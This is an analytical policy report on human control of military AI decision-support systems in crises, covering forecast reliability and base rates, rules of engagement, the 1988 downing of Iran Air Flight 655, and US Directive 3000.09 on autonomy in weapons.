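# Human control requirements for military AI decision support in crises

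## How an AI forecast reaches a crisis decision, and what human control can mean

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data to inform a human decision and does not itself apply force. These systems date back to the 1970s, when engineers wrote their rules by hand. Newer versions use artificial intelligence (AI) to learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some answer questions in plain language. A crisis is the hours or days in which a government fears an attack and has not decided how to respond. In a crisis, a system may supply a threat forecast, which is an estimate, often a probability, that an adversary will take a hostile step within a stated time. It may also supply a list of targets or a ranked set of military options.

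Political leaders commonly promise that people will stay in charge. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions (reported by UNRIC, a UN information service). The rules behind such promises mostly concern weapons, especially autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these weapons from decision-support systems by how harm comes about. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. The need for a person to act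 is a real safeguard only if that person is in a position to doubt the output.

Belief in an AI forecast matters most at the top of government. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that scholars and officials have concentrated on weapons and software that recommends targets, and neglected systems that inform a state's decision whether to go to war. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that the public, too, worries mostly about weapons, specifically fully autonomous lethal force.

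### What armed forces use in 2026

Most military use of AI is now in planning, targeting and assessing the results of attacks, rather than in firing weapons, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Blanchard and Bruun divide what these systems do into describing, predicting and recommending, and one product may do all three.

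The least dramatic job for AI decision support is describing the situation. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' transponder signals and social media posts, picks out vehicles and structures, and alerts users when a condition they have set is met. The company Primer sells software that translates intercepted Russian speech and summarises it in bullet points. Much of this information comes from the sellers, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it. Logistics staff use similar tools. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 of them in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, including one that summarised diplomatic cables about bases and overflight rights. *Transcom built about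 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cautions that the count rests on an interview with one official.

The controversy has been over systems that recommend actions. Israel's Lavender system scores people by phone metadata, social media links and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Its companion, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says a human operator must always approve a strike. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the Iran war, combines sensor data and supports targeting. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* (2026), Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, scans intelligence continuously and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, but leaves target selection to people.

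Prediction has the weakest public record. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy interviewed officials, academics and companies for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025) and found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They do cite reports that the firm Rhombus Power forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that Raven Sentry, a US military tool, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. These reports are weak evidence without a count of each system's false alarms. The finding dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the two obstacles behind it will probably change more slowly. Wars are rare, so a model has few to learn from, and an outbreak often depends on a leader who hides his intentions or changes his mind. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes predictions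 that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile in flight will land, but whether somebody will launch one tomorrow depends on a human decision.

### One warning, from sensor to order

Suppose country A is watching the coast of country B, where landing ships have left harbour and a missile brigade has left its barracks. Real headquarters organise this work in different ways.

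Satellites, radars and listening posts collect the first data. People chose where to point them days earlier, so the data may not cover, for example, part of a coast. A detection model then labels objects in the satellite images as launchers, lorries or nothing of interest, and discards detections below its confidence threshold. An imagery analyst can open an image and see that an object labelled as a launcher is actually a crane, but few people later in the process will look at the image again.

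Data fusion software then matches a radar track, a ship that has switched off its transponder and a phrase from an intercepted call, and assigns all three to one formation. A wrong match looks the same on the screen as a right one. The intelligence analyst can still ask for the separate reports and ask which of them share a source. This stage is easy to forget. Data in the new command network of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division may well be up to date, but it is no longer raw once it has passed through format translators and a shared data layer. Yet Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the division said in an interview for Osborn (2026), *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that the network gives the commander "the rawest, most up-to-date data".

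Next, a forecasting model compares the combined picture with earlier ones and produces a probability, or only an alert when the probability passes a threshold. An alert without the number doesn't show how far the probability was above the threshold. Balakrishnan and colleagues would treat such an output as one data point for an analyst to compare with others, not as finished intelligence. The analyst's most useful question here is what the coast would look like if B were only holding an exercise. In May 2024, China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. The ships at sea were consistent with all four readings that *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for the Singapore institute RSIS, lists as open at the time: political signalling, coercion, deterrence and preparation for conflict.

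Planning software takes the alert as given. It scores possible responses against fuel, range, available forces and time, and shows the few that score highest. Planners and the commander can reject any of these, but they have more trouble noticing a response that ranked ninth or one that nobody entered, such as telephoning the other side. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were rated viable. *The Machine Staff*, which reports the result, adds that the vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material beforehand. Much of the judgment had gone into that preparation, and a commander would not see it in the finished options.

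Someone then has to brief the leader, and software is now used at this stage too. An Army captain said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026) that an AI agent had cut the time needed to write spot reports for a White House task force on the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A person presumably spent some of those 20 minutes reading the sources. A summary always leaves something out, and it can easily omit a caveat or one agency's dissent. The intelligence chief can restore such doubts at this stage, but only if they have reached the chief. Tsolova's *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* (2024) summarises a study, commissioned by British intelligence bodies, of how to present AI-enriched intelligence to leaders.

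The people in the crisis room vary by country, but their roles are fairly constant. The head of government decides whether to use force and how much risk to accept. Ministers and advisers, in the United States the members of the National Security Council, debate what the adversary wants and what allies will support. They don't make the decision, but they largely determine which questions are discussed. The intelligence chief decides what the agencies will assert and with how much confidence. The commander decides how to carry out an order and may already have authority to defend his forces without asking. Legal staff judge whether each option is lawful. In the United States, an order goes from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander of the forces concerned. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer present, advises but does not command.

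Anyone in that room can question the forecast. To do it well, they need to know what an alert is worth.

### What an alert is worth

In an example with invented numbers, a model warns of an attack within 24 hours. It catches 95% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 2% of quiet days. The chance that an attack is coming also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are on days like this one. Many people would overlook this and put the chance near 95%.

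Imagine 100,000 such days.

| | Attack on 1 day in 200 | Attack on 1 day in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack coming | 500 | 20 |
| True alerts (95% of those days) | 475 | 19 |
| Quiet days | 99,500 | 99,980 |
| False alarms (2% of quiet days) | 1,990 | about 2,000 |
| All alerts | 2,465 | about 2,019 |
| Chance that an alert is true | 475 ÷ 2,465 = 19% | 19 ÷ 2,019 = 0.9% |

If *p* is the base rate, the chance of an attack given an alert is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

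A probability of 19% is nearly forty times the 0.5% that A's government started with, and it would justify more reconnaissance and some urgent telephone calls, but four in five such alerts are false. In the right-hand column, the same alert from the same model gives a probability of about 1%. The model cannot determine which column applies. That requires a judgement about B's politics, leader and habits, so a well-informed adviser can change the answer most by helping to set the base rate.

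The model's own percentages are also uncertain. Suppose its makers tested it on twenty past attacks, a generous number, and it caught nineteen. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. The false-alarm rate looks more certain because there are many days without an attack to test on, but most of those days come from ordinary peacetime. In a crisis both sides move forces as a precaution, and CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. If the false-alarm rate in a crisis were 5%, the 19% would drop to about 9%.

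A second report that also predicts an attack raises the chance of one from 19% to 92% if it has the same error rates and rests on wholly separate evidence, such as information from an agent inside B's general staff. Such reports would confirm 451 of the 475 true alerts and repeat only 40 of the 1,990 false ones.

Suppose instead that the second report comes from another model using the same satellite images and radar. Anything that misled the first model, such as a large exercise with real landing ships, can also mislead the second. If the second model repeats 99% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones, 470 true alerts and 1,791 false ones remain, and the chance of an attack rises from 19% to 21%. In a briefing, both this case and the previous one appear as "a second system confirms". An adviser will learn more by asking what the two systems have in common than by asking how accurate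 each one is.

### Four standards of control

Officials and campaigners use four phrases for the human role. Two of them are *human in the loop*, which means that the system cannot act until a person approves, and *human on the loop*, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. These two phrases describe a setting more than a machine. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, whose operator fires in manual mode and which engages targets by itself in "auto-fire" mode. The phrases are of little use for forecasts. Decision-support software applies no force, so a person always has to act before a shot is fired, and the software meets the in-the-loop standard as soon as it is installed, however good or bad its output is.

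US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the appropriate level depends on context. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action.

Many states and campaigners prefer the term *meaningful human control*. It has no agreed definition, although human control has been part of the international debate since the mid-2010s, according to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague. In a demanding version from Jungherr and colleagues, the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time and step in when something goes wrong, and must answer for the outcome. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human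 Rights Watch applies the standard of meaningful human control to every system used in military operations, including decision support, and asks that speed and scale stay within what users can mentally handle.

US Army forces in Europe want to process more than 1,500 potential targets a day with AI help, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter told Business Insider, as reported by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg in *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети* (2026). He insists that a human makes the final judgment, and he hopes the software will free analysts for the hard cases. At 1,500 a day, there would be one potential target every 58 seconds on average, so ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have less than ten minutes for each.

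### Approving an option and judging the evidence

Even unlimited time would not help a leader who is asked the wrong question. If his staff ask him to approve a particular response, he can check that it is lawful, that the forces exist and that it suits the threat as described. He can do all of this conscientiously and still go to war because an exercise was mistaken for a threat. To judge the evidence, he needs to ask what the analysts saw before the software sorted it, how often the model has produced false alarms of this kind, and who disagrees with the assessment. He must also be able to choose to wait and look again.

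Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led people to reject it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, measures this bias in a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public. Wood and colleagues add that the presentation of a recommendation can by itself incline people to accept it.

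*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It argues that experienced people can judge an AI system as they would any other part of the situation, even if they cannot inspect its workings. This seems right for the imagery analyst, who checks hundreds of detections and finds out which were actually cranes. It is much less convincing for a head of government, who may see one such alert in a term of office. Her control depends on people several steps earlier having the standing to call the alert wrong, and on someone conveying their objection to her.

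She may also feel bound to act before anyone has settled what the alert means. In a commentary for RSIS, Phua argues that responding to an alert takes less confidence than interpreting it, so a government raises readiness or moves ships as a precaution, and the adversary then reacts to that. He suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it limits later choices. Precautions like these need not involve firing a weapon, so a rule about who approves the shot would not cover them.

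### The law that applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight, and it covers AI like any other means of warfare, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. All of these duties fall on people, and they cannot delegate them to software. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC stated that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that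 they remain accountable for those determinations.

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A forecast of attack bears directly on a claim of self-defence, but the Charter sets no standard for how reliable the forecast must be. Humanitarian law requires forces to verify that a target is a military objective, but a missile brigade can be a military objective even if it was never going to fire. Soldiers and sailors with minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft means to attack cannot work from treaties, so their governments give them rules of engagement, which are orders that combine both bodies of law with national policy.

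## Rules of engagement and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

American rules of engagement build on the Standing Rules of Engagement. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the latest known version in June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. It applies to US forces in all operations outside US territory, in peacetime as well as war, and to the air and sea defence of the United States itself. The U.S. Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2005 version still seems to be in force. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) relies on it, and Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, an article from autumn 2025, gives 2005 as the date of the most recent update.

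According to the handbook, rules of engagement pass on guidance from the president and the secretary of defense, help with planning, and control the transition from peacetime to combat. A crisis happens during that transition, when ships and aircraft from both sides are already close together, nobody has ordered a war, and a junior commander may have to decide alone whether one has started.

### What a commander may treat as an attack

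Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these, so a commander does not have to wait for an attack before responding. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to obstruct a US mission.

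Much then depends on the word "imminent", which the rules define loosely. Officers at any level may assess whether a threat is imminent, based on all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity exists whenever another force commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, and it lasts only as long as that conduct continues. It therefore adds no second check on the evidence, because a commander who misjudges intent will also misjudge necessity. Proportionality lets the commander use enough force to respond decisively, even more than the other side used, but not more than the situation requires. If time and circumstances permit, he should first warn the other force and give it a chance to withdraw.

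Senior commanders adapt these rules to a mission through numbered "supplemental measures". Some measures need the approval of the secretary of defense, and others need that of a combatant commander, who runs operations in a region such as the Middle East. Lower commanders may use the rest unless a superior withholds them. Commanders at any level may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but they must tell him. Unless restricted, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic available. Only the president or the secretary may authorise US forces to defend foreign forces or foreign nationals.

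So the public text is only part of the rules. Just Security quotes Brigadier General Mark Martins, a retired military lawyer, who counted as many as nine lower levels of command at which officers add detail. In a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to end "stupid rules of engagement". He could do much of that by changing the rules for particular theatres, without amending the 2005 document.

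Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US units may also attack it without first seeing a hostile act or any sign of hostile intent. The paragraph on who may make that declaration is in a confidential appendix, and the government released it almost entirely blank.

### What is secret, and what the rules say about AI

The main instruction, the core definitions and the guidance on drafting rules are unclassified. The enclosures on operations at sea, in the air, on land, in space and in information warfare are secret or confidential, although many of their paragraphs are public. The lists of behaviour that may indicate hostile intent are mostly blacked out. In the maritime enclosure, the public text of one sentence ends after "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when".

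The public paragraphs on the use of force abroad don't mention AI. The definition of information operations does mention automated decision-making, as something US forces try to disrupt in an adversary and protect on their own side. To determine hostile intent, commanders must use their best judgment and the available information, including intelligence, political and military factors, and "technological capabilities". A forecast from an AI model would presumably count as available information. No public guidance specifies how much weight a commander should give it, whether to ask for its false-alarm rate, or whether an analyst must have checked it first.

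The enclosure on space comes closest to a rule about evidence. Before using force in self-defence in space, commanders must carefully consider how well they can obtain and assess useful information about the condition of satellites. They must also avoid actions that could escalate hostilities or interfere with another country's ability to detect missile launches. A similar rule could cover AI forecasts.

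### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the encounter from the ship's data tapes and the testimony of crews. The first edition of the current rules dates from 1994, but the rules for the Gulf already included hostile intent. After Iraq's mistaken attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the United States revised those rules and told its commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

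The cruiser's Aegis system linked a long-range radar to computers, screens and missiles. It could follow many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. Large shared screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but an operator had to read its altitude from a small read-out on his own console. The ship could also query an aircraft's transponder, which answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while only military aircraft use Mode II.

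That morning, the Vincennes and another US warship were fighting Iranian gunboats, after one of the boats fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude on the ship's tapes | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
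| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
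| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

The F-14 report arose because the identification supervisor did not keep his transponder query on the airliner. He had pointed it at the plane as it left the runway and needed to move it by hand to follow, but he left it on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals carried unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered in Mode II. The airliner sent only its civil code. Another sailor then typed "F-14" beside the airliner on the large screen.

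Captain Will Rogers told the admiral in charge of the task force that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral agreed, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data link to check the identification. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots, and loose equipment was falling. Rogers kept his screen on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer for information about the aircraft.

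Seconds before the decision, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was yelling. His console showed that the aircraft was climbing. The air-warfare officer had the same figures on a console directly in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking at them. He testified that he trusted the men he worked with and "had no reason to doubt them".

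Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

### Was the machine right?

Fogarty concluded that the recorded data were valid, that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Navy medical officers explained the false reports as "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what they already expect. For example, several of the crew remembered that the aircraft was at about 7,800 feet when they fired, but it passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

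The errors spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor.

The officers believed trained colleagues over an accurate display, so their mistake was not automation bias. The captain's approval of the shot did not correct it. There are several problems with concluding that the machine was right and the people were wrong, which is roughly how Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the findings when they leaked.

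The tapes were accurate, but the crew's displays left out or obscured important information. The large screens did not show altitude, which would have contradicted the report of a dive. The transponder query stayed in place when the aircraft moved, and the system did not make this obvious, so the operator saw a real military code next to the wrong aircraft. Fogarty recommended changes to both the screens and the query. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his air-warfare officer had done at their consoles, so the account of their actions there relies on testimony.

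The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the airliner. Its captain judged it harmless, partly because he had detected no fighter radar and knew how limited the F-14 was against ships. Two members of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. A correct reading was therefore possible, although the aircraft was not heading straight for the Sides and the ship was not in a gunfight. The following year, the captain publicly criticised the Vincennes for being too aggressive.

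The warnings are also disputed. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the ship sent them on the wrong frequency and addressed them to a nonexistent F-14. This is only partly consistent with the Navy's record. The calls to an Iranian fighter went out on a military frequency, but the Vincennes also made calls on the international distress frequency. Those calls were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and the Navy conceded in its report that such wording did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant. The airline crew, busy with the climb, probably wasn't listening.

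The ship's crew told the airliner that the ship was in international waters. In 1992, after an investigation by Newsweek and ABC News, Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been inside Iranian territorial waters.

Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that, even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He said an attacker could have used a civil code or flown in an air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received "clear evidence" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. If that was the test, it reversed the burden of proof, and the airliner had almost no way to show that it was not hostile. Crist disagreed with Crowe about the data and thought that the last report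 of a dive may have been pivotal.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted within the rules of engagement, given the information presented to him, and recommended no change to the rules. Nobody was disciplined, and the defense secretary withdrew a private letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air-warfare officer. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon did plan to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

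By the same logic, a commander who reasonably relied on a false AI forecast could also be within the rules. The 2005 definition leaves some room for argument, because it refers to facts known to "US forces", not just to the commander. The airliner's true altitude was on consoles throughout the control room. The public text does not settle whether unread information in a ship's computer counts as known.

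### Whether a forecast can show hostile intent

Rogers gave two forecasts among his reasons for firing in 1988: a warning of increased danger over the Fourth of July weekend, and a prediction of more Iranian hostility in the 48 hours after an Iraqi victory. His air-warfare officer admitted that the holiday warning had influenced him. Both forecasts made an attack easier to believe, though neither was about this aircraft.

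Suppose a commander off the coast of country B receives the alert from the previous section, which gives a 19% chance of attack within 24 hours. The alert alone cannot show hostile intent, and neither could a forecast of 80%. The rules require a force to have demonstrated its intent, and a forecast about a country's plans doesn't identify which ship, aircraft or missile unit is about to use force. The public parts of the rules set no percentage above which a forecast would be enough.

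The chance of an attack on a given day is much higher than the chance that a given aircraft is attacking. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air-traffic centre, or about 250 a day. If an attack would involve four aircraft on a day with 250 civil flights, and the chance of an attack that day is 80%, an aircraft picked at random has only about a 1 in 80 chance of being an attacker. If the chance of an attack is 19%, the figure is about 1 in 330. These odds are only starting points, because an aircraft that takes off from a military airfield during a battle and flies towards the ship is not a random one. But the commander still needs to get most of his evidence from the aircraft itself.

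The commander first needs to know what the aircraft is. The enclosure on air operations lists things to consider before firing, including how hard identification is, whether civil aircraft are present, and whether the crew might be lost, in distress, defecting or hijacked. When feasible, a US pilot should intercept an unidentified aircraft and look at it. The commander also needs to know whether the aircraft can hit him from where it is, and what it is doing: whether it has switched on a targeting radar, how it responds to a warning that clearly identifies it, and whether it keeps coming after a chance to turn away. For B's missile brigade, the equivalent behaviour might be fuelling, raising launchers or sending an order to fire that is intercepted. Leaving the barracks is weak evidence, because the brigade would also do that for an exercise.

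A commander should also ask how many of the reports he receives are independent. Besides the petty officer, three other men on the Vincennes believed the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that it wasn't clear they had reached that conclusion independently. A forecast can create the same problem, because a crew that has read it may interpret what they see to match it.

An 80% forecast would still justify precautions short of firing. It could also affect the use of force indirectly if staff cited it to request looser supplemental measures or to persuade someone to declare B's navy hostile. After such a declaration, a captain would only have to identify a ship as belonging to B's navy before firing on it, so the forecast would have influenced the use of force before he saw the ship. The public rules do not specify how strong the evidence for a declaration must be.

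### Imminence, for a captain and for a president

Lawyers disagree about whether captains and governments should use the same test for hostile intent. The standing rules apply one definition to the defence of a nation, a unit and an individual, but a captain with a missile thirty seconds away is in a very different position from a cabinet with a day to think. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, a law-review article, Army colonel Corn calls for recalibrating the rules on the use of force. The rules on counter-drug missions already contain a stricter wording, under which hostile action is imminent only when "all available facts" indicate that it is about to occur. However, that definition is meant to keep US personnel away from a fight and does not govern when they may shoot.

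The Standing Rules of Engagement bind the forces, so a president who decides to strike first isn't applying them. His domestic authority comes from the Constitution, which makes him commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. The two branches have never agreed on how much force he may order alone. Just Security argues, for example, that the strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean in September 2025 had neither authorisation from Congress nor a clear basis in national or unit self-defence.

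Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally, to mean that a state may not use force because of a forecast, however high its stated probability, until an attack has at least begun.

Others, including successive US governments, accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from Daniel Webster, then US secretary of state, in a dispute over Britain's 1837 raid on the steamer Caroline. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no moment for deliberation. A forecast covering the next 24 hours would usually fail that test, since it leaves time to telephone the other government.

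Under a looser approach, the test is whether the state would lose its last real chance to defend itself by waiting. That could permit a strike on B's missile brigade just before it disperses into the hills, even if its launch is a day away. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 to weigh several factors, including how immediate and probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it. He was writing about armed groups, but the US government later adopted similar language.

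Bethlehem's approach is the only one of these that explicitly takes a forecast's percentage into account, and it is also the riskiest. If the feared harm is large enough, a government could argue that 19% is sufficient, although most such alerts are false. Even a government that waited for 80% would, in one case out of five, attack a country that was not about to attack.

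## Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and the gap around decision support

US weapons that can find or follow a target by themselves are subject to Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as well as to the rules of engagement that govern when a commander may fire. The directive is an internal order that binds the whole Defense Department. It governs how engineers design these weapons, how the services test them and who must approve them. It does not promise to keep a human in the loop, though many people think it does. It affects threat forecasts only very indirectly.

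### The version in force

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) described the new version as the first major update. Michael Horowitz, whose office receives requests for approval under the directive, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change from the 2012 policy. In its announcement, the department mentioned advances in technology and its own requirement to reissue directives at certain intervals. The main practical differences were a clearer review process and a new working group to help senior officials with reviews. The Arms Control Association saw the clearer process as a way to get autonomous weapons onto the battlefield more easily.

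A third version of the directive was due by 3 September 2026. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and telling him to review it every year. No updated text has come to light, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Press reports up to early December do not seem to settle whether the department has issued an update. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department's new command for drones and robots should begin operating by October 2027.

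NSPM-11 gives little detail about what the updated directive should contain. It orders an update that ensures the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The public memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. However, the order refers to "AI systems" in general, so the drafters could extend the directive beyond weapons.

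### Three classes of weapon

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not wait for permission to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

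A weapon's class depends on who selects the target, so even a sophisticated weapon can be semi-autonomous. A homing missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship. Semi-autonomous weapons may also search for potential targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, and time the shot.

The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, without picking out each vehicle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the department for not making clear how tightly defined such a group must be. The directive is clear that a general class of target, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. It is harder to apply to the article's example, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance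 spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may attack some that were never in the formation, and it is hard to tell whether the operator selected any of them.

Classification also depends on what the department intends. Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack, as Just Security recounts. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval, even if its crews only ever use the semi-autonomous one. But a weapon that could choose its own targets can count as semi-autonomous if the department does not intend it to have an autonomous mode. Field commanders need specific approval before using or modifying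 such a weapon to operate autonomously.

### What designers, testers and trainers must do

The directive's best-known sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not specify when they must exercise that judgment. They may do so before launch, by choosing the area, time limit and kind of target, and not intervene afterward.

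The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the phrase appears nowhere in its policy or definitions. By definition, an autonomous weapon attacks without a person approving each target, and the department set out a procedure for approving such weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That may well be current practice, but the directive contains no such restriction.

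Official statements add to the confusion. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The quote comes from a Bloomberg story, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, about a revised targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine predicts a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. The 2023 directive would not rule out that shift, as long as the weapons went through any required review.

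Most of the directive concerns whether a weapon will do what its commander intended. Testers must check the weapon's hardware and software, then try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the area and time the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. After the first operational tests, testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The services must also watch for changes in the battlefield that call for more testing.

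The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The drafters evidently also worried about excessive caution, since they added that this requirement does not mean never engaging targets.

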